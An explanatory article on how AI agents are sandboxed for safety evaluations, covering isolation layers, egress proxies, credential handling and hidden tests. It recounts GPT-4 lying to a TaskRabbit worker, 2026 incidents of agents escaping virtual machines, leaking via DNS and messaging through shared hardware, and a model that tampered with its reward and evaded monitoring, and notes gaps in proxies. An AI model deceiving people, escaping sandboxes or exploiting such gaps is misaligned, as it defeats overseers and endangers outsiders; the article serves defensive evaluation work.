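# Sandboxing Safety Evaluations of AI Agents: Isolation, Simulated Harm and the Release of Test Materials

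## What is a sandboxed safety evaluation of an AI agent?

In a sandboxed safety evaluation, researchers give an AI agent the means to do something harmful inside a computing environment built to contain the harm. An *agent* here is a language model that runs in a loop and can act through tools, such as a shell (a program that takes typed commands), a browser or an email account. AI companies run these tests on their own models, often before release, and government institutes and independent groups run them too. The results help companies decide what safeguards a model needs before the public can use it. The tests are difficult to design because researchers learn very little unless the agent has something to act on, but giving it real means could let it do real damage.

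### One run, from prompt to score

One example is a capture-the-flag challenge, an exercise also used to train human security specialists. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the usual form. The model receives a fictional scenario in which a secret piece of text, the flag, is stored on another machine on the network. It must break into that machine and retrieve the flag, by any method.

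The run starts in the *harness*, the trusted program that calls the model, passes its tool calls into the sandbox and records the run. One widely used harness is the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, which is open-source and splits every evaluation into a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset pairs each input with a target. Here the input is the prompt with the scenario, and the target is the flag. The solver produces a final answer from the input. For a quiz question, it only needs to send the prompt and collect the reply. For an agent, the solver contains a *scaffold*, the prompts and code that turn a model into an agent by listing its tools, returning the result of each step and prompting it for the next.

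Suppose the model first tries to find out which machines are on the network. A language model can only produce text, so it writes a *tool call*, a short passage in an agreed format that names a tool and specifies what to do with it. The harness reads the call and executes it in the *sandbox*, an isolated environment that here contains a few machines that simulate an invented company's network. The model receives a list of addresses as text. It picks one, writes another call, reads the result, and continues until it submits an answer or hits a limit the evaluators set in advance. The scorer then compares the answer with the flag, and the run succeeds if they match.

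The prompts, model outputs, tool calls and results together make up the *transcript*. Engineers at Anthropic call each attempt at a task a trial, and they run several trials per task because a model's outputs vary from one run to the next, so the reported score is usually a rate. One of their examples shows why it helps to read transcripts as well as scores. An agent failed the evaluation as written, although it had found a better solution for the user than the one the test expected. A passing score can also mislead, because a matching flag proves that the agent obtained the flag but not how it did so.

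### Can it, and would it?

The run above measures whether an agent can break into a machine, but gives little evidence of whether it would do so unasked. Researchers call the first a *capability* and the second a *propensity*. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) roughly defines a model as capable of X if it would usually succeed at X when it tried, barring unfavourable conditions. It defines a model's propensities as its behavioural tendencies. For example, a model may know how to talk somebody through making a bioweapon and still decline to do it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses the same "if it tried" account, which comes from philosophy, and separates competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it on a given occasion).

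In a capability test, the evaluators ask the agent outright to do something harmful, as in the capture-the-flag prompt. In a propensity test, they typically give it an ordinary task and leave a *harmful affordance* within reach, meaning an action that would do damage if it were real. For example, an agent tidying a mailbox might come across a password to an account it has no legitimate reason to access. The evaluators watch what it does with the password over many trials.

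The basic case for sandboxes is that evidence about an agent's safety has to come from what the agent does, so the agent needs an environment to act in. Asking the model what it would do would be far easier, but the *Questionnaire Responses* paper rejects that approach. Researchers also cannot yet work out what a model would do from its inner workings, and the same paper holds that practically all useful safety assessments at present are assessments of behaviour.

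Behaviour mixes the two quantities, though, and a bare score does not separate them. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) sets out the problem formally. The standard model of test results, which comes from the statistics of school and aptitude exams, gives the chance of success in its simplest form as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)),

where θ is the ability of the test-taker and b the difficulty of the task. The chance is one half where ability equals difficulty, and more ability always helps. Propensities do not work like that. A reckless agent fails at a delicate job, and so does one too cautious to start. The paper therefore gives each task a lower and an upper limit on the propensity scale. At either limit the chance of success is about one half; between them it climbs to 1 in the middle of the band, and outside them it falls away. In the paper's example for risk aversion the limits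 lie at −3 and 1, and the ordinary capability curve drops out as a special case.

Its experiments covered four tendencies, including risk aversion and a readiness to give opinions on unfamiliar subjects, and showed that differences in propensity led to predictable differences in performance between systems of similar capability. None of the four is a harm in itself, so the result supports the method more than any claim about dangerous agents. A follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), provides material for measuring more propensities. Its procedure includes using system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task, to move the model up and down the scale. If prompts can change a tendency that much, a propensity measured under one set of instructions may not hold under another.

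*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* also has an example closer to safety. A system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks. An evaluator who saw only the low score might conclude that the system could not persuade anyone, because the score does not distinguish a refusal from a failure.

### Why the safeguards come off

Because of this ambiguity, capability tests often run with the deployed safeguards switched off. Anthropic releases its models with monitoring and classifiers (programs that detect and block misuse). A test that left these safeguards in place would largely measure the classifiers, so Anthropic runs its cyber capability tests without them to learn what the underlying model can do.

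Safety training changes the model itself, so it remains in place when the classifiers are switched off. Developers sometimes test "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training, but the models in the runs that Anthropic's post describes still had it. A model with safety training may hold back on some tasks, and its score would then understate what it could do if someone trained that behavior away.

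Testing a model without its safeguards shows how much the safeguards have to hold back, which can't be learned with them on. Such a test probably exaggerates the danger of ordinary use, because the public never uses the stripped-down model. This difference matters more for propensity tests, since removing a model's safety training changes its tendencies. A test of what an agent would do once deployed therefore has to use the version that will be deployed, with the instructions it will get.

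Switching safeguards off also makes safety depend more on the sandbox. In a capability test, evaluators deliberately remove most of the layers of protection that would help stop an attack in deployment, and they instruct the agent to attack something. Anthropic says that testing this way is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained, and that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in the incidents it reported.

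### Who can get hurt

The agent under test could damage the evaluators' own systems. It issues every command that runs in the sandbox, and the evaluators cannot know beforehand how competent it is or what it will attempt. In *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the UK AI Security Institute names accidental damage to infrastructure as its main current concern. It also increasingly tests whether agents can escape their sandboxes, and it is researching defences against models that might attack the sandbox of their own accord. To protect their systems, evaluators isolate the agent from the host machine, the wider network, credentials and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic, for example, runs the evaluations described in its post on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data.

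An evaluation can also affect people who never agreed to take part, such as the owner of a server that the agent attacks or a stranger who answers its message. They have no reason to expect a test. When Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations during evaluations in 2026, the two that Anthropic had reached by the time of its post had not noticed. Isolation protects outsiders too, but with isolation alone the agent has nobody to deceive and nothing to steal, so evaluators supply simulated targets, such as an invented company or a fake inbox. The test itself produces the result of a *simulated action*, which touches no real person or outside system. Where the agent does change something, evaluators try to make the action *reversible*, so that restoring the environment to a saved state removes every effect. Simulated targets protect outsiders only if isolation also keeps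 the agent from reaching real ones.

The last group may never encounter the agent being tested. A good capability test produces a working scaffold, a set of tasks with their solutions, and transcripts that record which approaches succeeded. Someone could use these *artefacts* to build a harmful agent, whose victims would have no connection with the evaluation. The seriousness of this risk depends on the *uplift*, the reduction in cost, time or skill that an artefact gives such a person compared with what they could already obtain. Isolation and simulated services such as fake inboxes don't prevent this harm, because it begins after the sandbox has shut down. The remaining safeguard is release policy, the choice of what to publish, redact or withhold. Withholding materials, however, prevents outsiders from checking the results.

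### From ARC Evals to Inspect

All three dangers were present in the best-known early case. In 2023 ARC Evals, the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, which later became METR, tested whether early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could gain resources and evade human oversight. In METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (17 March 2023), the team's Beth Barnes described a controlled environment "with researchers in-the-loop for anything that could be dangerous".

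OpenAI describes the evaluation in the system card, the safety document in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI gave ARC early access to several versions of GPT-4, but not the final one, and ARC could not fine-tune them. ARC put the model in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this program, running on a rented cloud server with a little money and an account for calling a language model, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself harder to stop. The tasks included phishing a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server and hiding traces on the current one. ARC found that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own. The card calls the assessment preliminary and says that fine-tuning for the task could change the outcome.

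One task involved TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for odd jobs. It is now a stock anecdote about AI deception, and retellings often blur who did what. ARC, not OpenAI, ran the test. ARC Evals' record shows the agent filling in a job form and offering $20 to anyone who would open an account for it with a service that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors. According to the system card, a worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. Prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker helped. The model came up with the lie, but *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which draws on the fuller technical account, adds that the researchers had supplied the TaskRabbit credentials and explicitly suggested hiring a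 worker.

*AI Finds A Way* concludes that the incident proved GPT-4 capable of social manipulation. That seems fair for one conversation in which the model had a good deal of help. The incident is weak evidence of propensity, because a single lie, in a task that called for getting past a check on robots, gives no rate at which GPT-4 deceived people. The paper also refers to a "tightly constrained sandbox". That may describe the agent's tools, but it does not describe the worker's position, because a real person on a live website received a false answer and only human supervision limited the damage.

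ARC was also cautious about releasing its materials. Later in 2023, it published a fuller description of its work on GPT-4 and Claude but left out the transcripts and the details of the agents. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, a post arguing for more openness, noted these omissions at the time.

Close human supervision of this kind is impractical for large numbers of runs. Anthropic began its cyber evaluations in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. In July 2026 it had to review 141,006 past runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. At that volume, software has to provide most of the protection. Inspect, which dates from May 2024, includes much of what ARC had built for itself, such as agent scaffolds and logs. It also lets evaluators write rules for approving individual tool calls, so a researcher can still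 intervene at important points. The sandboxing toolkit came later, with ready-made environments of different strengths, and the UK AI Security Institute has helped METR, Apollo Research and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to adopt it. The institute built its own toolkit because existing sandboxes had important limitations. Some, for instance, could run Python code securely but gave the agent no access to the internet or to file systems, which a realistic task may well need.

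## How is the agent cut off from the network and the host machine?

Isolating an agent means controlling which tools it can ask for, what its commands can do to the machine that runs them, and where those commands can send traffic. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats these as separate axes, which it calls tooling, host and network. Tightening one does little for the others. An agent inside a strong virtual machine can still attack a stranger's server over an open internet connection, and cutting that connection does not stop the agent from wrecking the computer it runs on.

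In August 2025 the institute published a sandboxing protocol with its toolkit, to help evaluators decide how much isolation a test needs. The institute leaves the decision to the senior person responsible for the evaluation and a technical lead, who weigh the risks of each case. The toolkit supports containers on a single machine, containers spread over a cluster, and full virtual machines for high-risk tests.

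### Sending commands in from outside

Inspect itself stays outside the sandbox and sends commands in, so nothing happens inside that Inspect did not start.

Part of each tool runs outside the sandbox. UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, a page of the Inspect documentation, gives the example of a tool that lists files. The model's call goes to Python code in the harness. Only the listing command that this code issues runs inside the sandbox. The rest of the tool has the harness's access to files and the network, so a tool that fetches a web page in its own code fetches it from outside the sandbox, however tightly the evaluators have restricted the container.

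The sandbox's network rules also don't cover tools that model providers run on their own servers, such as web search. METR's *Isolation Levels* advises evaluators to treat enabling such a tool as granting network access, and to leave it off in high-risk tests that are not about that tool. Hawk, the METR platform that the page documents, runs Inspect evaluations on a cluster and can reject model requests that use these tools. The error message names the rejected tool but not the setting that would allow it, because the caller may be the model under test.

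Inspect also has a "local" option that runs commands directly on the evaluator's machine, with no sandbox. Hawk rejects this option at every level of isolation because it would give the agent's commands access to the harness's credentials and files.

A harness kept outside the sandbox can still be attacked, because it has to read whatever the sandbox sends back. The institute expects that agents may in future craft their output to attack Inspect's own Python code. Inspect already caps command output at 10 megabytes and file reads at 100 megabytes, but these limits are meant to stop a runaway command from filling the evaluator's memory.

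### Whose kernel serves the agent?

Host isolation depends mostly on the *kernel*, the core of an operating system, which manages memory, files and devices. Whoever takes over a kernel controls everything that runs on it. Programs make *system calls* to the kernel to open files or start other programs.

An ordinary container, such as one created by Docker, shows a group of programs only their own files and processes, but their system calls go to the host's kernel, which also serves every other container on the machine. This protects well against accidents, because if an agent deletes every file it can find, only that container's contents are lost, and the evaluators can start another. A container protects much less against an agent that exploits a flaw in the kernel. Such an agent need not be malicious. A speaker at the 2026 AI Engineer World's Fair, a conference for software developers,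 pointed out that an overzealous agent might try to obtain administrator privileges to finish its task, and that an escape on a shared cloud machine could expose another user's data.

Evaluators can strengthen a container without changing its kernel. They can run the agent as an ordinary user instead of the administrator, *root*, although UK AISI warns them not to rely on this, because a capable model may become root inside its container anyway. They must also keep the host's software up to date, since Inspect checks that Docker has the features it needs but not that its security updates are installed. An agent that can write to a folder shared with the host could alter the files that configure later runs and so give later agents more privileges. Inspect therefore blocks writable shared folders unless the evaluators explicitly allow them.

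gVisor puts a substitute kernel between the container and the host. The substitute runs as an ordinary program and answers the agent's system calls itself, so an exploit written for the host's kernel lands on different code. The substitute also has a restricted set of requests that it can make to the real kernel. One side effect could mislead evaluators who test for escapes. METR notes that some dangerous-looking controls appear open inside gVisor although an ordinary container locks them, because gVisor only imitates them and using them never affects the host. It tells evaluators to score such a test by whether the agent reached the host. UK AISI released a benchmark for this kind of test, SandboxEscapeBench, in March 2026.

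A *microVM* is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, kept apart from the physical machine by a layer of software called the *hypervisor*. Hawk offers two kinds: Nitro Sandboxes, which use Amazon's cloud hypervisor, and Kata. An agent that takes over the kernel of a Kata machine is still inside that machine, and would need a flaw in the virtualisation software to reach the host. The technology news site The Stack reports an expert's view that microVMs make a successful chain of exploits substantially harder but not impossible.

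Full virtual machines work on the same principle, and each reproduces a complete computer. The institute's toolkit provides them through Proxmox, a system for managing virtual machines.

| Environment | Kernel that answers the agent | What the evaluators give up |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's | Protection if the agent exploits a kernel flaw |
| gVisor | A substitute that runs as a program on the host | Graphics processors |
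| Nitro microVM | Its own | Graphics processors; flexible memory and disk; 32-bit programs, unless enabled; tools that build their own sandbox, including some browsers |
| Kata microVM | Its own | Graphics processors; 32-bit programs; fast program starts on its closed networks; more than about 8 gibibytes of traffic per machine |
| Full virtual machine (Proxmox) | Its own | The Dockerfiles that define most container tasks |

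Some of these drawbacks affect what a test can measure. On Kata's closed networks, each program has to wait until the system has recorded its start. With half a processor, a loop that started programs one after another started about 35 a second, compared with about 410 on the network where programs don't wait. The difference disappeared when 64 such loops ran at once, so the wait slows tasks that involve many small steps done in order. An agent with a time limit could fail such a task because of the sandbox's delays.

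None of Hawk's hardened environments can use a graphics processor. A task that trains a small model, for example, has to run in an ordinary container, even in a batch that otherwise uses the strictest setting. To make up for the missing kernel boundary, METR recommends either blocking internet access, monitoring the agent more closely and requiring human approval of its actions, or using dedicated machines.

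Hawk has two levels of isolation. At *standard*, a sandbox is usually an ordinary container. At *strict*, it gets a hardened environment, its containers run without special privileges, and root keeps only a few of its usual powers. If the cluster cannot supply a hardened environment, Hawk does not start the run. METR also assumes that hostile code in a task could bypass every check in the harness, so the cluster's control server checks each container's final specification again and rejects any setting that nobody has reviewed.

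### Deny by default

According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, a new Hawk sandbox can reach only the other containers in the same sandbox and the cluster's name service (DNS, which turns names such as example.com into numerical addresses). Evaluators have to request any further access. The cluster's network software enforces these rules outside the container, so an agent cannot loosen them by changing its own settings. In an ordinary container, this protection still depends on the boundary between the container and the host, since an agent that controlled the host's kernel could interfere with whatever ran there.

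Whether a task can reach the internet by default depends on the system that runs it. If a researcher runs a task in Docker through Inspect and supplies no network configuration, Inspect generates one that switches the network off. If the researcher writes a configuration file, perhaps only to cap the memory, that file replaces the generated one entirely, and Docker allows outgoing internet connections by default. UK AISI therefore tells evaluators to repeat the network-off setting in their own file. Hawk's cluster would block network access even if the file didn't mention it. An evaluator who moves a task from one system to another has to check again that the network is off.

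Hawk's levels also determine who can open the network. At the standard level, the task's own sandbox definition sets network access. Researchers often run tasks that somebody else wrote, and one line in a task file can open the whole internet to nearly every container in the sandbox. At the strict level, the person launching the batch of evaluations decides, and Hawk won't start a task configured for internet access if that person has allowed none.

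That person can write an *allowlist*, a list of the only destinations the sandbox may contact. It replaces any allowlist in the task. If a host is missing from the list, connections to it fail during the run, but Hawk shows no error. Refusing these connections is safer than allowing them, but it can distort a result. An agent that cannot download a package it needs will score badly, and its score will look the same as that of an agent that could not do the task.

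Some containers should have no network access even when the agent does. For example, an agent that could reach a container holding the reference solutions or hidden tests might copy the answers. Hawk lets the task cut such a container off from the internet, DNS and neighbouring containers. The harness can still reach it through the cluster's control system to score the run.

Hawk also keeps runs apart by giving each one its own identifier. Its rules let a run send traffic only to containers with the same identifier and to outside destinations the evaluators have allowed. Two agents working on the same task in separate runs therefore can't share answers over the cluster's network or damage each other's environment. METR cautions that only these rules on outgoing traffic separate the sandboxes, because the section of the cluster they share is not a boundary in itself.

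In a cloud data centre, some of the most sensitive destinations are internal. The cluster's machines share a private network, and cloud providers run a *metadata service* at a fixed internal address, where a machine can get information about itself and, often, temporary credentials. Hawk blocks sandboxes from both, regardless of the task's configuration. Even a sandbox with full internet access cannot reach the cluster's machines, its control system or other runs.

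An agent cut off from the network can still learn about its surroundings. UK AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox that could reach only language models outside it, through internal proxies, and prompted it to find out what it could. The agent identified the institute from domain names in the network configuration and security certificates. It also inferred the operator's full name and worked out a timeline of the institute's research. Evaluators who don't want an agent to know who is testing it therefore also have to remove identifying information from the environment.

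### Limiting what a request can do

An allowlist of hosts gives only coarse control, because most websites both send and receive data. At its strict setting, Hawk therefore usually routes outgoing traffic (*egress*) to the listed hosts through an *egress proxy*, a program outside the sandbox that makes requests on the agent's behalf. Web traffic is normally encrypted between the sandbox and the site, so Hawk gives the sandbox a certificate that makes its programs trust the proxy, and the proxy opens its own encrypted connection to the site. The proxy can then read each request before passing it on.

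The proxy checks the *method*, the word at the start of a web request that specifies its type. For a listed host, it accepts GET, which fetches a page or file, and two related methods, HEAD and OPTIONS. It refuses POST, which programs use to submit forms and upload files, and allows at most one byte of attached content. GitHub and two similar sites are exceptions because copying a project from them requires a POST, but the agent still cannot send changes back.

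Evaluators can write narrower rules that name a host, a method and a path, for example to cover only one organisation's pages on GitHub. Before checking a request against the rules, the proxy puts its path into a standard form and removes headers that could disguise the request. The proxy can also add a password or key to a permitted request, so that the sandbox never holds the credential. It logs the requests it forwards and many of those it refuses, but METR describes the log as best effort and does not rely on it for enforcement.

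The proxy doesn't work with all software. A program has to support proxies to reach a listed host, and some Java programs and the remote-login tool ssh do not. A browser that keeps its own list of trusted certificates can't open encrypted pages through the proxy. If a task needs the whole internet, evaluators can allow everything, but in most configurations they then lose the proxy's log and its limits on methods.

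### Four requests from one sandbox

Suppose a programming task needs packages from PyPI, the public index of Python software. The researcher runs the task at the strict setting and allows the hosts pypi.org, which holds the index, and files.pythonhosted.org, which holds the package files.

The agent first installs a package. The installer sends a GET request for the index page, and settings that Hawk placed in the container direct the request to the proxy. The proxy finds the exact host name on the list and accepts the GET method. It then looks up the address, confirms it is public, checks the site's certificate and fetches the page. The installer requests the file from the second host in the same way. If the researcher had listed only pypi.org, the index would have loaded but the download would have failed, because listing one host does not allow requests to related hosts.

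Next the agent tries to upload a package to pypi.org. The domain is on the allowlist, but the proxy blocks the upload because it sends the package in a POST request.

This second outcome depends on the environment. Kata's closed networks use their own proxy, which checks the host but does not apply Hawk's limits on request methods. METR's example of a request they do not stop is an upload to a package index. The upload would also get through if the cluster's operator had switched off Hawk's proxy, because each listed host is then open to every kind of request. A researcher who picks Kata for its stronger kernel boundary could therefore lose a restriction on uploads without changing the allowlist. A Nitro microVM has its own kernel and uses Hawk's proxy, so it avoids the trade-off between the two.

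The agent then requests a page from a site that is not on the list, and the proxy blocks the request. A program that ignores the proxy settings and tries to connect directly also fails, because the cluster's network rules only let the sandbox connect out through the proxy.

Finally, the agent sends a request to the cloud's metadata service. The list cannot permit the service's numerical address, because it accepts only host names. The proxy also will not connect if a permitted name resolves to an internal address. A rule blocks direct connections to the metadata service from every sandbox in the cluster. This request would succeed only if the evaluators made several mistakes at once, whereas a single setting determines whether the upload succeeds.

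Data can still leave the sandbox through Hawk's proxy. METR states that limiting the method does not limit "what a path, query or header can carry out". A site that receives a GET request also receives any text the agent has put in it. The proxy prevents ordinary uploads of large files, but it can't guarantee that nothing from the sandbox reaches an allowed host. How much this matters depends on the host and on what the sandbox contains. Solutions to an unpublished dangerous-capability test would be useful to someone who found them in a package index's records, while the contents of a toy programming task would be worthless.

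Evaluators can avoid contact with the public host by supplying packages internally. Willison found this arrangement in the sandbox where ChatGPT runs code for its users (*What we learned today about this ChatGPT "container" environment*, 2026). The sandbox blocked general outgoing connections, but package installers could fetch packages through curated internal proxies. A proxy that agents can reach, however, becomes part of the boundary. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was breached. According to The Stack, OpenAI attributed the first step to a previously unknown flaw in an internal package proxy that it had deliberately let its agents use, and the design of the sandboxes was not the problem.

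### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

OpenAI first responded by stopping its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, sets out the new requirements. Code written by a model now needs a stronger sandbox, as does any software that a model's output could compromise, a danger UK AISI foresees for its own harness. OpenAI also redesigned the network so that breaking into one workload or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. It removed vulnerable services that workloads had shared and reduced accounts' permanent permissions.

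OpenAI reported that the changes caused great cost and delays to its research. In August, a significant number of workloads had still not been moved to the new environments.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, posted on 23 October, describes an "offline world" for its models. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* explains that this is an indexed store of saved web pages, where agents can practise searching and browsing without touching a live site. OpenAI considers live access unnecessary for training and for most evaluation. Huxiu's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026) describes the layers around each task. A restricted container limits the files and programs the agent can reach. The container runs inside a light virtual machine with its own kernel, so breaking out of the container does not give an agent access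 to the server. Firewalls around the server limit its connections.

On 20 September, a model in training used a misconfigured name service to get limited access to the internet. A name service that forwards lookups to the outside can carry information out even when ordinary web connections are closed. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers and restricted lookups to approved domains and types of record. On the strictest of Kata's networks, METR deals with this problem by having the host answer each lookup with a placeholder, so the virtual machine never receives a real address.

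OpenAI then set teams of its most capable hacking models to attack isolated copies of its infrastructure, and gave them the code and configuration details. Their targets included the connections that OpenAI had kept for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying that the agents found vulnerabilities "in almost every one of these services" and gained limited internet access. They also escaped from virtual machines. Agents in separate virtual machines on the same physical computer exchanged messages through shared hardware, although Huxiu notes that most of those trials included hints on how to do it. OpenAI says that it patched the flaws, tightened the network rules and reported its findings to the vendors.

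A real agent would not normally start with details of the sandbox's design, so these results probably overstate how easily one could escape. They are still a reason not to rely on any single layer of isolation, including virtual machines. According to OpenAI's summary, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit "while concealing their activity from our monitors". That claim covers the isolation and the monitoring together. According to Diario TI, outside evaluators have not verified all of the fixes.

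It is also unclear whether the environment is now fully cut off. In October OpenAI said its environment still had some links to outside networks, which were needed to run and monitor experiments. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes perimeters that "cut the entire cluster off from the internet". The company may have closed the remaining links in between, or the later description may be less detailed. In the same post OpenAI says the lesson from July is that it should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models.

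### What Anthropic changed

In the incidents Anthropic reported in July, a partner's test environment had unintended internet access, so Anthropic's models did not break out of anything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

Anthropic had done much of the hardening of its own clusters earlier, in a company-wide security effort that began in April. It temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating, and retired some shared services. Anthropic says this work missed evaluations, especially those run by other organisations.

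After July the company moved its high-risk internal cyber tests into stronger sandboxes and had unreleased models search its virtualisation software for weaknesses. It also built a classifier that watches for a model probing its environment aggressively, trying to escape or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now use a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The only permitted outside connection is to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox.

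Anthropic also ran automated monitors over transcripts from its recent internal evaluations. In tests that used the company's sandbox tooling, the monitors found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources. They did find misconfigurations that models had made use of, but none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. Automated monitors can miss things, and these are one company's records, but they suggest that mistakes in setting up a sandbox are more common than successful attacks on one. A stronger kernel boundary doesn't protect against a network left open by mistake. Hawk refuses to start a run that asks for unapproved access, which is meant to prevent that mistake.

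### Why not simply unplug the cluster?

Members of the public ask OpenAI's security staff this question often enough that one engineer complained about it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), a report in Greek, gives his answer that training draws on many resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that separating AI data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving the research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the added safety would justify the burden for a company that did it alone.

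OpenAI's change a few weeks later partly answers this objection. Anthropic had started restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, so neither company was acting entirely alone. The store of saved pages also shows that a model can practise browsing without a live connection. But OpenAI did not take on the full burden Adler described. In October it still had the outside links its staff used to run and monitor experiments, and its own agents had found flaws in almost all of the services it had kept connected.

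## How are credentials and model weights kept out of reach?

Network rules limit where a sandbox can connect, but they can't protect a secret once it has leaked, because a stolen key works from any computer with an internet connection. Evaluators therefore try to keep valuable secrets out of the sandbox. These include *credentials* (the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to a service), the material used for scoring, and the weights of the model under test.

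### One model call in Hawk

Each step an agent takes starts with a call to a model. The company that serves the model identifies its customer by an *API key*, a secret string sent with each request. In METR's platform, Hawk, the sandbox never has this key, and normally the harness doesn't either.

A researcher who launches an evaluation logs in through the organisation's identity provider, the service that manages staff accounts. The provider issues a short-lived, signed *token* that lists the researcher's groups. With Hawk's default login service, the token expires after an hour. The harness, which METR calls the runner, writes a request to the model, attaches the token and sends both to a gateway.

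According to METR's *LLM Proxy (Middleman)*, the gateway then checks the token, confirms that the researcher's groups may use the model, and forwards the request to the model's provider with a key that only the gateway holds. The reply returns to the runner by the same route, and the runner carries out any tool call in the sandbox. The sandbox contains neither the provider's key nor the gateway's address.

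A thief could use the researcher's token only until it expired, and only to call models open to that researcher through the gateway. A provider's key, by contrast, typically works until somebody cancels it.

The runner also needs access to storage to save its logs. According to METR's *Security*, a program called a token broker exchanges the researcher's token for temporary storage credentials tied to one job. A second token, issued by the cluster, proves which job made the request, so that a runner with broad permissions can't get credentials for somebody else's evaluation and reach its files. By default, though, Hawk only logs a warning if the second token is missing, and may still issue the credentials if the researcher's permissions cover the request. A thief with the researcher's token might therefore reach stored files as well, unless the operators have switched on strict enforcement.

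Researchers can also bypass the gateway and give the runner their own provider key. The key is still outside the sandbox, but the runner has open internet access and loads code from the task, so a hostile task could steal the key without the agent's help.

### What a key in the sandbox would undo

If the evaluators put the key in the sandbox so that the agent's program could call the model directly, they would also have to open a connection to the model company, which the agent could use for its own requests. It could send out anything it found in the sandbox as part of a prompt. It could also start more copies of the model, whose outputs would not appear in the transcript and whose actions the harness's monitors would not check. If the company offered web search on its own servers, the agent could get information from the internet without connecting to any other site. If the key leaked,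 deleting the sandbox would not cancel it.

Because of these dangers, Anthropic requires outside partners to keep the keys out of the sandbox and asks them to check the configuration before every evaluation.

An incident at METR shows how expensive a leaked key can be, although it happened outside an evaluation sandbox. In March 2026 a researcher was running agents on a personal cloud machine that also held an API key. The login check failed without any warning, leaving the machine open to the public for several days, and an attacker took the key. METR (2026) reports that over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model credits, which the developer had given METR for free.

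METR was slow to notice partly because its evaluations normally use enormous amounts of model output. Its staff were also used to odd errors about usage limits, and the credits were free, so there was no bill to alarm anyone. But the key gave access only to public models, and the attacker could not get credentials for unreleased ones from the machine because the researcher had none. METR has since added spending alerts where it can and tightened its rules on keeping credentials on other people's machines.

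Some tasks need a credential, for example to copy a private code repository. Hawk's proxy can add one to a permitted request without giving it to the sandbox. However, some web pages repeat a request's headers in their reply, which would reveal the credential to the agent. METR therefore tells evaluators to name the exact paths to which the proxy may send it. In METR's example for GitLab, a site that hosts code, the credential only allows reading repositories, so an agent that obtained it couldn't use it to change anything.

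### Hidden tests and reference solutions

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the scorer can keep its copy of the flag in the harness and compare the agent's answer with it there. A programming task is harder to protect because the hidden tests have to run the agent's code. If the tests are stored in the agent's container, the agent may read or change them before it submits its work.

Evaluators can instead put the tests in a container that Hawk has cut off from the network. The harness then copies the agent's finished work into that container and runs the tests there. But if that container and the agent's are ordinary containers on the same machine, they share a kernel, and an agent that took over the kernel could read the tests.

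It takes fewer resources to copy the tests into the agent's container after the agent has stopped. The agent can't read them in advance, but it may already have altered the software they depend on. Running the tests in a clean container avoids this problem.

An agent that has seen the tests can write code that does nothing but pass them, and an agent that can edit the scorer doesn't need working code at all. In both cases the score no longer measures capability, and evaluators who trust the score will overestimate what the agent can do. If they discover the leak later, they have to check every run that used the same setup. They can't correct the affected scores, because nobody knows how the agent would have done without cheating.

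A leaked reference solution is also a security problem when the task is dangerous. In a hacking challenge, the solution may be a working attack. An agent that finds it gains an attack it might not have been able to build, and the solution could leave the sandbox through any open connection.

Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real training environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, this model was willing to tamper with its own reward function, the program that scores it during training, and repeatedly tried to get around monitoring so that it could cheat on a task. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the cybersecurity simulations it ran on both, so the result applies most directly to models that have learned to cheat.

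Opportunities to learn it are fairly common. In a spring 2026 review, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production training for problems ranging from exploitable scoring to broken tasks. Test environments are built from similar parts, so they probably have some of the same faults.

### Where the weights are

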